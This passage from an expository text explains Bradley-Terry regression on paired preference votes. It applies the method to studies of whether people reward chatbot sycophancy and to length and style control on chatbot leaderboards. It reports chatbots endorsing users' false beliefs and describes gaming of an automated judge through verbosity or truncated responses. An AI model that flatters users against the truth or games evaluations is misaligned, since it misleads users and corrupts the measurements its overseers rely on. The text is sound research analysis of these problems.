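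This situation, called separation, occurs when some weighted combination of features is never lower in the chosen response than in the rejected one, and is higher at least once. It can occur even if no single feature predicts perfectly. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) cites a 1984 proof by Albert and Anderson that at least one coefficient is infinite if and only if the data are separated.

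Software may report an infinite estimate as a finite number without warning. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games, including 17 that the Philadelphia 76ers played and lost. The program printed no warning and estimated the team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97. The true estimate is minus infinity, and its standard error is infinite. A test based on the printed numbers would find no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

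With thousands of votes, separation is unlikely for common features such as length, but it is a risk for rare ones. Suppose responses with a rare feature beat responses without it 80% of the time, but only five comparisons include one of each. The responses with the feature have a 33% chance of winning all five, which would make the estimated coefficient infinite.

Collinear features cause a different failure. If two features always differ together, as tokens and characters would if every token had the same number of characters, maximum likelihood can determine only a combination of their coefficients. For the 130 mixed comparisons alone in the example, any pair of coefficients that adds up to 0.811 fits equally well, including 0.811 and 0, or 5 and −4.189. The log-likelihood therefore reaches its maximum along a line instead of at a single point. Static features cause the same problem when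 the model also estimates a separate strength for every chatbot.

For models with item strengths, a condition that Ford published in 1957 covers both kinds of failure. As Hunter (2004) states it in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, however one divides the items into two nonempty groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. The condition fails for groups that are never compared, such as chatbots that answer only French prompts and chatbots that answer only English ones. It also fails if the groups are compared but one wins every time, because doubling the strengths of all its members always raises the likelihood. Fang and colleagues note that the condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique, finite estimate. It can fail in ordinary data. Hunter had to remove four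 of the 87 drivers in the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car racing series, because they had come last in every race they entered.

In a model with only features, all comparisons share the same coefficients, so Ford's condition is unnecessary. A finite, unique estimate requires only that the feature differences be neither separated nor collinear.

### Penalties and priors

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood. A ridge penalty uses the sum of their squares:

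ℓ(w) − (λ/2)·Σ wj²

Here the sum runs over features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty subtracts λ·wj from the slope for each coefficient, so the pull toward zero grows with the coefficient's size. It also adds λ to every diagonal entry of the information matrix, so the penalized log-likelihood curves downward in every direction and has exactly one peak.

A ridge penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior in which each coefficient has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√λ. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, and the penalized estimate is the peak of that distribution.

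A Laplace prior has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. It corresponds to a penalty of λ·Σ |wj|, which pulls every nonzero coefficient toward zero with the same force λ, whatever its size. If the log-likelihood's slope at zero is no steeper than λ, the estimate is exactly zero. With 60 wins in 100, that slope is 10, so any λ of 10 or more removes the feature from the model. Sharma and colleagues used a Laplace prior in their study of sycophancy.

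Kosmidis and Firth study a penalty that needs no λ. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which is largest when every prediction is 50%. For a single yes-or-no feature, this is equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss to the data. The next table compares the three remedies, with λ = 1 where it applies.

| Data | No penalty | Ridge | Laplace (highest point) | Kosmidis and Firth |
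|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, 60 wins in 100 | 0.405 | 0.389 | 0.364 | 0.401 |
| One feature, 100 wins in 100 | Infinite | 3.36 | 4.60 | 5.30 |
| Two features that always differ together, 90 wins in 130 | Any pair that sums to 0.811 | 0.398 each | Any two nonnegative numbers that sum to 0.775 | Undefined |

In the second row, the data show only that the coefficient is large, so the penalty determines how large. The ridge estimate in the last row is unique because, for a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the two coefficients are equal. The penalty would produce the same even split if people cared only about length. The Laplace penalty is the same for any split of the total between two nonnegative coefficients. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, describes an extended Bradley-Terry model with a penalty on either absolute values or squares, which it uses to prevent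 overfitting and make the solution unique. With exact duplicates, only the squared penalty guarantees uniqueness.

A strong penalty can dominate a small data set. With a normal prior of standard deviation 0.2 (λ = 25), the coefficient from 60 wins in 100 falls by half, to 0.200. With 6,000 wins in 10,000, the same prior lowers it only to 0.401. The penalty's effect also depends on the feature's units. A penalty that barely changes a coefficient per token would heavily shrink the equivalent coefficient per thousand tokens, which is one reason to rescale the features before fitting.

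Penalized estimates are too close to zero on average, but they vary less from sample to sample. Their standard errors need careful interpretation, because a narrow interval around a shrunken estimate may miss the true value. Kosmidis and Firth point out that their penalty always gives finite estimates and standard errors, so the usual interval will always miss a true coefficient that is large enough.

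### An alternative to Newton's method for strengths

Newton's method has to invert the information matrix, or solve an equivalent set of equations, at every step. That is trivial for ten features but expensive for thousands of competitors. Hunter's paper popularized a simpler approach for strengths. With Wi for the number of wins by item i and Nij for the number of times that i and j met, each round replaces every strength by

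new γi = Wi / (the sum of Nij/(γi + γj) over every opponent j)

MM stands for minorization-maximization. The algorithm builds a simpler function that touches the log-likelihood at the current strengths and lies below it elsewhere, then moves to the strengths that maximize this function. The log-likelihood is never lower than the simpler function, so no round can make the fit worse. If item 1 beats item 2 in 60 of 100 contests and both strengths start at 1, the update gives 60/50 = 1.2 and 40/50 = 0.8. Their ratio, 1.5, is already the maximum likelihood estimate.

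Hunter compared the methods on the remaining 83 drivers, using a version of the model for full rankings. MM took 26 rounds and 0.22 million arithmetic operations, while a safeguarded Newton's method took 10 rounds but 14.45 million operations. The two sets of estimates agreed to more than twelve decimal places. For ordinary paired comparisons, MM is the algorithm Zermelo used in 1929, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). That paper proposes a rearranged update that is over a hundred times faster in some cases. All of these algorithms reach the same maximum of the likelihood, so the choice between them affects only the computing time.

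### Three kinds of standard error

The standard errors in the worked examples come from the Hessian. They are large-sample approximations, valid if the model is right and the votes are independent. Hunter adds a technical warning that they don't estimate the true standard deviation of the estimate, because there is always some chance, however small, that a competitor wins every comparison and gets an infinite estimated strength.

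Sandwich errors drop the assumption that the model is right. They replace the variation that the model predicts with the variation in the actual residuals, y − p. The variance is

J⁻¹·M·J⁻¹, where entry jk of M is Σ (y − p)²·dj·dk

The formula is called a sandwich because M sits between two copies of J⁻¹. For 60 wins in 100 comparisons, the residual is 0.4 for each win and −0.6 for each loss, so M = 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 24. This equals J, so the standard error is again 0.204. The two methods give different standard errors when the model's predictions are wrong for some kinds of comparison, for instance if extra length improves an answer's chance of winning up to a point and then reduces it.

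When the model is wrong, a sandwich standard error describes the uncertainty in the best-fitting coefficients but doesn't correct the model. Those coefficients depend on which comparisons are in the data. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair of chatbots, to estimate the strengths that would fit best if every pair were compared equally often.

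The bootstrap estimates the error from the spread of the coefficients when the model is refitted many times. Each refit uses a new data set of the same size, drawn with replacement from the original comparisons. In the example of 60 wins in 100, nearly three quarters of the resampled data sets contain between 55 and 65 wins, which correspond to coefficients between 0.20 and 0.62.

Chiang and colleagues compared bootstrap and sandwich intervals by replaying 213,576 votes and by running simulations. The two often looked identical. In the replay, the sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples and narrower in large ones, so the site adopted them.

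The bootstrap can also fail for rare features. Suppose a feature differed between the two responses in only five comparisons, and the response with the feature won four of them. The original estimate is finite, at ln 4 = 1.39. But the single loss has about a 37% chance of being absent from a resampled data set, and without it no finite estimate exists. Adding a penalty when refitting keeps the estimates finite, but their spread then depends on the penalty.

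Fang and colleagues call the theory of confidence intervals and tests "largely undeveloped" for models that combine free strengths with features. They are describing data in which the number of competitors grows with the number of comparisons. An arena with dozens of chatbots and thousands of votes for each is closer to the classical setting, so the ordinary formulas are probably adequate if the votes are independent.

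### Many votes from one person

Votes by the same person are often not independent. Someone who dislikes tables will vote against them repeatedly, so their tenth vote adds less information than a first vote from someone new.

Suppose the 100 comparisons came from ten people who voted ten times each, and six of them always chose the response with the table while four never did. The estimate is still 0.405 and the standard error from the Hessian is still 0.204, even though the data contain only ten separate opinions.

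A clustered sandwich error allows for this by adding up each person's residuals before squaring them. With one feature that always differs by 1, the six people who like tables each have a total of 10 × 0.4 = 4, and the other four have 10 × −0.6 = −6. The filling is then M = 6 × 16 + 4 × 36 = 240, and the standard error is √240/24 = 0.645. That is √10 times the naive figure, and the 95% interval runs from −0.86 to 1.67. (Ten people are really too few for the clustered formula to be reliable, since it needs many clusters.)

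If each person casts m votes and any two votes from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)·ρ times what it would be if all votes were independent. With ten votes per person and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error in the example rises from 0.204 to 0.281.

By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. If everyone had voted equally often, a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same user would have raised the standard errors by only about 8%. A few very active users would raise them further, because the increase depends more on heavy voters than on the average voter.

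*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) applies the clustered formula to votes from an arena for AI agents that operate computers, clustering by judge. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, also sums residuals within clusters, but builds them from pairs instead of people. Outside researchers often can't cluster arena votes by person. The Arena data set used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) doesn't identify voters, so the paper has to treat each vote as coming from a separate user.

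The problem applies to the bootstrap too. Zilinskas and colleagues drew 1,000 resamples of individual battles from the French arena, and they acknowledge that this treats battles as independent. They also resampled whole weeks to check for changes over time, but they say this is no substitute for clustering by user. Resampling users, with all their votes, would solve the problem if the data identified them. Published intervals for coefficients from anonymous votes are best read as lower limits on the uncertainty.

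### How far the estimates can be from the truth

A standard error describes one dataset. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a general guarantee of the estimated coefficients' accuracy, which holds for any sample size if latent quality is a weighted sum of known features. The paper is about training chatbots, where the features are numbers from inside a neural network, but the result applies equally to features such as length and bold text.

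Let ŵ be the estimated coefficients, w* the true ones, k the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Let S be the average over comparisons of the matrix whose entry jk is dj·dk. For any λ above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√[(ŵ − w*)ᵀ·(S + λI)·(ŵ − w*)] ≤ C·√[(k + ln(1/δ))/(γ²·n) + λ·B²]

C is a fixed constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, I is the identity matrix, and B is an upper limit on the length of the coefficient vector. The number γ is the smallest value that p·(1 − p) can take:

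γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G))

where G is the largest possible gap in latent quality. If no feature vector is longer than L, then G = 2LB, because two vectors of length L can differ by as much as 2L. (Zhu and colleagues write LB in their lemma for pairs but 2LB in a later theorem that covers the same case. The larger value is the safe one.)

If no features are collinear, S is invertible and λ can be zero. The left side is then the root mean square of (ŵ − w*)·d over the comparisons in the data, which measures the typical error in the estimated gap between two responses. This error shrinks in proportion to √(k/n) or faster, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Large gaps loosen the bound, because a near-certain outcome provides little information about the coefficients. With G = 2, γ is 0.105, and with G = 6 it is only 0.0025. The formula is unsuitable for calculating actual error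 bars because its constant is unknown and γ is a worst-case value.

The bound limits the error only as weighted by S. If responses rarely differ in some direction, an error in that direction hardly changes the gaps in the data, so the bound allows it to be large. For example, if a yes-or-no feature differs in 1% of comparisons, independently of the other features, the bound on its coefficient is ten times looser than for a feature that differs in all of them. A direction can also be a contrast between features. In the example with length and bold text, the data contain 3.6 times as much squared variation along the sum of the two features as along their difference, so the bound is √3.6 ≈ 1.9 times looser for the difference. This is close to the ratio of 1.8 between the standard errors.

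Such errors matter when a developer uses the coefficients to choose or train responses that are unlike the ones people compared. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the response with the highest estimated quality is worse than the best one by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n above one. In the same case, a cautious rule that lowers the estimates for responses poorly covered by the comparisons has a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n.

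If more votes can still be collected, a better option is to ask people to compare responses whose feature difference the existing data cover worst, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. In the example, this means comparing a long response without bold text with a short one that has it. If the coefficients are as estimated, 100 such comparisons would cut the standard error of each coefficient from 0.165 to 0.114. Using the 100 comparisons on long responses with bold text and short ones without it would cut it only to 0.158.

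## Testing whether people reward agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. One suspected cause is training on human comparisons, because people may tend to choose responses that agree with them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested for this tendency using a Bradley-Terry model with features. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors of people's choices, though its effect was small. It is harder to say whether people reward sycophancy, because users are often right, and agreeing with them in those cases isn't sycophantic.

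### Turning a language model's answers into feature differences

The comparisons came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs at random. They had the chatbot Claude 2 brainstorm properties that might matter and then merged the ones that meant much the same. This left 24 questions, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic, funnier or more concise. Two of them concerned agreement. One asked which response agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated, and the other asked the same about those the user had only implied. (The main text counts 23 features, probably because it reports these two as one.)

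For each question, GPT-4 read the conversation and both responses, then answered A, B, or C if the two were about equal. These answers become +1, −1 and 0. Suppose a user is sure that a cactus needs water every day. Response A offers a daily watering schedule, and response B warns that the roots will rot. GPT-4 might answer A for agreement, B for truthfulness and C for humor, so the feature differences are +1, −1 and 0. If the crowdworker picked B, the outcome y is 0, and the comparison counts slightly against agreement and slightly for truthfulness.

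The labels don't measure the size of a difference, so a response that is slightly more agreeable than the other gets the same +1 as a fawning one. Each coefficient therefore describes the average effect of whatever differences GPT-4 detected.

### What the regression found

Sharma and colleagues gave every coefficient a Laplace prior with a scale of 0.01. They chose this scale because it gave the best predictions of held-out choices. In the notation of the previous section, this is a penalty with λ = 100. They drew 6,000 samples from the posterior distribution and reported the median of each coefficient with a 95% interval.

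Such a strong prior matters even with 15,000 comparisons. If a feature differs in 8,000 of them and the response with the feature wins 56% of the time, the feature on its own would have a coefficient of 0.24 without the prior and about 0.19 with it. If the feature differed in only 2,000 comparisons, with the same win rate, the prior would shrink the coefficient to about 0.04. A feature's rank therefore depends on how often GPT-4 labeled the two responses as different, as well as on how much people cared about the feature.

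The fitted model, which uses two dozen readable labels, correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 71.3% of 1,000 held-out comparisons. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was correct about 72% of the time. The standard error for a test set of this size is about 1.4 percentage points, so the gap is negligible.

Even the largest effects, with coefficients of 0.24, raised a response's probability of winning only from 50% to about 56%. The model's accuracy comes from combining features that favor the same response. For example, a response that leads on ten features with coefficients of 0.12 each has a predicted win rate of 77%.

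Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. In the cactus example, these two effects would favor different responses.

The figure for matching beliefs is the combined effect of the two agreement features. Their coefficients had a posterior correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair, so Sharma and colleagues considered the separate estimates unreliable. As with length and bold text in the previous section, the data determine the sum of the two coefficients better than their difference. Reporting the sum is therefore reasonable, but the sum applies to a response that agrees better with both the stated and the implied views. If each coefficient were 0.12, a response that agreed better with only one of these views would win 53% of the time instead of 56%.

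### How stable the ranking is

Sharma and colleagues refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. They also removed features one at a time to imitate the effect of an unmeasured property. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the best predictors of people's choices, but authoritativeness was a better predictor under some conditions.

Neither check is very demanding. Any two of the six subsets share four fifths of their data, so they are likely to give similar results. Removing a known feature shows the effect of omitting a property similar to those on the list, but the list may lack an important property of a different kind. For example, none of the 24 questions is directly about length. Labels such as "concise" and "rigorous" cover it only partly, and length had one of the larger coefficients in Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of Arena votes.

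The correlations between the other coefficients were mostly weaker than 0.3, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that they had enough data to separate the features. That is a fair conclusion about sampling error, but weak posterior correlations don't show that GPT-4 labeled the features correctly or that agreement wasn't a proxy for something missing from the list.

### A similar regression on arena votes

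In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied nearly the same method to 5,240 votes from Chatbot Arena. They first asked a language model to compare the two responses directly, but it reported too many slight differences, so they had GPT-4-Turbo rate each response from 0 to 3 on most of their 29 properties. They recorded only the sign of the difference in ratings, as +1, 0 or −1. They used a weaker Laplace prior, with a scale of 0.1, and fitted a separate model for each kind of prompt.

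In the 388 comparisons where the user had expressed a subjective stance, human voters most favored answers that supported that stance. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, it most favored answers without severe errors. In the category for chitchat and value judgments, correcting the user's mistakes was among the three properties that human voters liked least.

This supports the 2023 result with different voters, chatbots and labels. However, 388 comparisons are few for so many coefficients. Even if the two responses had differed in their support for the user in every comparison, the standard error would be about 0.1, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Supporting a subjective stance is also often fine, because a user who prefers the mountains to the beach has made no mistake.

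### What labeling errors do to the coefficients

Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labeling. They accepted that some labels would be wrong but thought this unimportant in such a large dataset. A large dataset reduces random variation in the estimates but doesn't remove the bias from wrong labels.

Suppose the more agreeable response wins 56% of the time, and GPT-4 mislabels which response is more agreeable in 15% of pairs, at random. The response labeled more agreeable then wins 0.85 × 56% + 0.15 × 44% = 54.2% of the time. These errors lower the estimated coefficient from 0.24 to 0.17, and collecting more comparisons does not correct it.

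Systematic labeling errors can create a false effect, unlike random errors, which usually hide a real one. If GPT-4 tends to label whichever response it rates higher as having every good feature, including agreement, then the agreement coefficient will partly reflect the response's general quality. The regression can't correct for this, because the quality labels also come from GPT-4.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how reliable such labels are. Three language models graded responses to the same prompts for how far they validated the user. Depending on which two graders were compared, they agreed on which response was more validating, or that the two were equal, for only 54% to 61% of 14,201 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.29 and 0.41.

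The main grading method did better on the simpler task of judging whether a single response agreed with the user inappropriately. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 responses, and all 24 of its errors were false alarms. But the regressions depend on which of two responses is more agreeable, and the graders often disagreed with each other about that.

Language models may also favor flattery more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to make them more flattering while trying to keep everything else the same. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. If GPT-4 has the same bias, it may have labeled flattering responses as better written or more truthful. The regression would then attribute some of flattery's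 effect to those features.

### When the user is right

A more basic problem is that the agreement questions ask about the user's preferences as well as their biases and beliefs. If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, a lentil curry agrees with their preferences better than a beef stew does. A crowdworker who chooses the curry is rewarding the chatbot for following instructions.

Including truthfulness in the regression doesn't solve this. The model adds one amount for agreement and another for truthfulness, so it assumes that agreement is worth the same whether the user is right or wrong. To test that assumption, an analyst could add an interaction:

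q = w1·(agrees) + w2·(agrees × user is wrong) + other features

The model gives agreement with the user a weight of w1, plus an additional weight of w2 when the user is wrong. A test for sycophancy therefore needs w1 + w2, the value of agreeing with a user who is wrong. The model needs no separate term for whether the user is wrong, because that term would be the same for both answers and would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

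Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided the data instead of fitting an interaction. Their grader classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other categories. It then scored each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation). They kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim.

They did this for HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four responses. They split each four-way choice into three pairwise comparisons. Their main measure, a win-loss margin, is how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

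| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Win-loss margin | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Win rate of the more agreeable response, leaving out equal pairs | 58.8% | 58.9% | 52.5% |
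| Equivalent coefficient | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for validating responses weak and argue that this weakness undermines the simple account that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter. Their margins look small partly because they include many pairs in which the two responses were equally agreeable.

### Comparing the margins with the 2023 coefficients

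Equal pairs pull a win-loss margin toward zero but don't affect the coefficient in a Bradley-Terry model with a single feature. The last two rows of the table convert the published percentages into the result such a model would give. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 58.8% of the unequal pairs, slightly more than the largest effect in the 2023 study (about 56%).

The raw association in the 2026 study is therefore no weaker than the earlier one. But the 2026 margins are unadjusted, so they include the effect of anything that tends to accompany agreement. If agreeable responses are also longer, warmer or more relevant, those features account for some of the 58.8%, and adjusting for them would lower it. If agreeable responses are less truthful, adjusting for truthfulness would raise it, because people would be choosing them despite their errors. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other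 features, and their prior shrank the result further. The two studies also used different graders, and only the later one excluded conversations without a claim. We therefore can't conclude from the difference between 56% and 58.8% that the effect has grown, or from the 10.6% margin that the earlier study exaggerated it.

The comparison between datasets is more informative because the same grader scored all three. The association is much weaker in Community Alignment, even without the equal pairs.

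### Agreeing with users who are wrong

The margins also depend on what the user said and how they said it. In the table below, openness is the grader's judgment of how willing the user seemed to hear disagreement.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
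| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Valid, low openness | +19.3% | +21.8% | +8.6% |
| Invalid, high openness | +6.7% | −3.5% | +4.1% |

The results for valid claims support the view that people often reward agreement for good reason. Invalid moral claims, such as a one-sided complaint about a friend, are a better test of sycophancy. For these claims, the margin is +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, the largest in the table, but −2.3% in Community Alignment, so people in these datasets don't share one general attitude toward being contradicted.

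Bhattacharjee and colleagues show any group with more than 100 comparisons, so some of these groups may be small. With 100 comparisons, half of them equal, the standard error of a margin is about 7 percentage points. In a group that small, the true margin could easily be zero if the measured margin were −2.3%, but a measured margin of +23.4% would still be clearly positive. The three pairs from each four-way choice also share a preferred response, so the 32,891 comparisons in Community Alignment provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would.

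A second measure counts only inappropriate agreement, where the response fails to challenge a claim that calls for a challenge. The margins are +2.3% in HH-RLHF, +2.0% in Chatbot Arena and +0.1% in Community Alignment. They are small partly because, again, the grader flagged both responses or neither in most pairs (80% to 87%). When it flagged only one, people tended to choose that response in HH-RLHF (58% of the time) and Chatbot Arena (55%), but not in Community Alignment (about 50%).

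People reacted more strongly to the opposite mistake, challenging a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, when just one of the two responses did this, it won only 26% of the time. A developer who penalized all agreement would risk making this mistake more common.

### Agreeing with the user or with the voter

In an arena, the person who votes also wrote the prompt. A response that agrees with the user therefore agrees with the voter, and researchers can't tell from the votes which kind of agreement matters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, distinguish two explanations: a voter may like responses that support the user, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the response that seems correct. They conjecture that training on votes from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training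 on votes from independent judges.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a chatbot write two kinds of response to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers, who were not the users themselves and couldn't look anything up, judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. In this experiment, a preference for the agreeing response may reflect ignorance of the facts more than a liking for flattery.

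The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment shows how people respond to skilled sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often people prefer ordinary sycophancy.

The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a different kind of sycophancy. Its rewritten responses added praise, such as telling users that they were absolutely right to ask about exercise. People split evenly and so seemed indifferent to the praise, though with only 100 pairs the true rate could be ten points higher or lower. They may still care whether a chatbot takes their side in an argument.

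### From people's choices to a chatbot's behavior

Training a chatbot on people's choices does not necessarily make it more sycophantic, even if people reward unwarranted agreement. Shapira and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it would. Their result depends on comparisons between a response that endorses a false belief and one that corrects it. If the preference model fits people's choices exactly, light training increases sycophancy when the log-odds of those choices favor the endorsing response on average.

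Averaging log-odds can give a different answer from counting wins, because a few cases in which people firmly reject a false endorsement can outweigh many in which they mildly favor one. Suppose the endorsing response wins 55% of the time in nine tenths of such comparisons and 5% of the time in the rest. It wins half the time overall, so the win-loss margin is zero. But its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−2.94) = −0.11, so light training would reduce sycophancy.

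When Shapira and colleagues scored responses with publicly available preference models, responses that endorsed the user's false belief scored higher on average than the others on about 30% to 40% of prompts containing one. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects with the preference model used to train Claude 2. Selecting responses that it scored highly reduced some forms of sycophancy, but left more sycophancy than selecting with a version of the model that they had prompted to value truth.

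Sycophancy can also arise before developers use any preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it at successive stages in the training of three openly documented language models. Developers usually train a model on large amounts of text, then on example responses, and then on preferences. After the first two stages, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine tests, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Human preferences could still have contributed earlier, because the example responses may come from older chatbots trained on such preferences.

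A coefficient of zero for agreement also doesn't guarantee that a dataset is harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training pairs in which 5.93% of the preferred responses and 6.41% of the rejected ones showed agreement with the user. A regression on agreement would give a coefficient close to zero, but a language model trained on these pairs still learned sycophantic agreement.

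## Removing length and formatting from chatbot rankings

The sycophancy studies reported feature coefficients as their result, but people who run chatbot leaderboards use them to correct scores. The coefficients show how much length and formatting add to a response's chance of winning, so that amount can be removed from each chatbot's score. An influential early version, from 2024, adjusted a leaderboard judged by a language model. Chatbot Arena applied the idea to human votes later that year.

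### Length control for an automated judge

The AlpacaEval benchmark scores chatbots on 805 instructions. The chatbot and a fixed baseline (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) each respond to every instruction, and a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the chatbot's response is better. The average of these estimates is the chatbot's win rate.

AlpacaEval's designers did not adjust for length at first, because the data they checked showed that people had a similar preference for long responses. This became a problem once developers were competing for leaderboard places. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how much verbosity alone could change a score. When they told the baseline chatbot to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary responses rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win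 rate fell to 22.9%.

They therefore asked what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. Their logistic regression has three terms:

P(chatbot m beats baseline b) = σ[(θm − θb) + φm·tanh(D/s) + (ψm − ψb)·γx]

The first term is the difference between the two chatbot terms. The second adjusts for length, where D is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φm is the length coefficient. Extra length matters less and less because tanh flattens at −1 and 1. The value of tanh is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three. The third term adjusts for the instruction, where γx is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline and ψ measures how strongly a chatbot's results depend on that difficulty.

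Dubois and colleagues estimate γx once, using data from all the chatbots. They then fit the other parameters separately for each chatbot, so that adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the earlier scores.

If the lengths are equal, D is zero and the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average, over all instructions, of what remains:

σ[(θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb)·γx]

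Suppose a chatbot's term is 0.4 below the baseline's, its length coefficient is 0.5, and its responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, which makes the length feature 0.76. Ignoring the instruction term, the regression predicts that the chatbot wins σ(−0.4 + 0.5 × 0.76) = 49.5% of the time. If the responses were equally long, it would predict σ(−0.4) = 40.1%.

The adjustment made scores much less sensitive to verbosity. The baseline's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% when it was told to be concise to 51.6% when it was told to be detailed. Claude 2.1 still scored 18.2% with the concise instruction and 30.3% with the detailed one, but part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since shorter answers also leave things out.

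Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, overtaking an open chatbot based on Mistral, whose responses were nearly twice as long and which fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The chatbots that fell furthest in the rankings were open ones trained on preferences, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses.

Removing the effect of length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so luck could account for some of it. The Arena ranking was not adjusted for length at the time, and its voters also liked long responses. The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, the automated judge, favored length more than they did.

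Giving each chatbot its own length coefficient, φm, lets a developer cheat by cutting a chatbot's bad responses to a few characters and leaving the good ones alone. The short responses nearly always lose, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A weak penalty on φm lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, because it makes the regression attribute poor results to the chatbot term first. The penalty had no visible effect on chatbots that weren't cheating.

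A simpler correction averages a chatbot's win rate on instructions where its response was longer than the baseline's with its win rate on those where its response was shorter. This correction did worse against the same attack, which raised the score by 40.8 points because a few responses in one group can dominate the average.

### Chatbots and style in one regression

In August 2024, Li and colleagues set out to explain two oddities in the Chatbot Arena ranking. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap chatbot, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude chatbots ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. Their method, style control, adds four features to the arena's regression: the number of tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. (Chatbots produce the last three with Markdown, a simple code for formatting text.)

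The table shows how three invented votes among chatbots P, Q and R would look in the data. In the chatbot columns, +1 marks the chatbot on the left and −1 the one on the right. The table includes two of the four style columns.

| Left response | Right response | P | Q | R | Length | Headers | Left won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 600 tokens, 3 headers | Q: 400 tokens, 1 header | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
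| R: 300 tokens, no headers | P: 500 tokens, 2 headers | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.25 | −1.00 | 0 |
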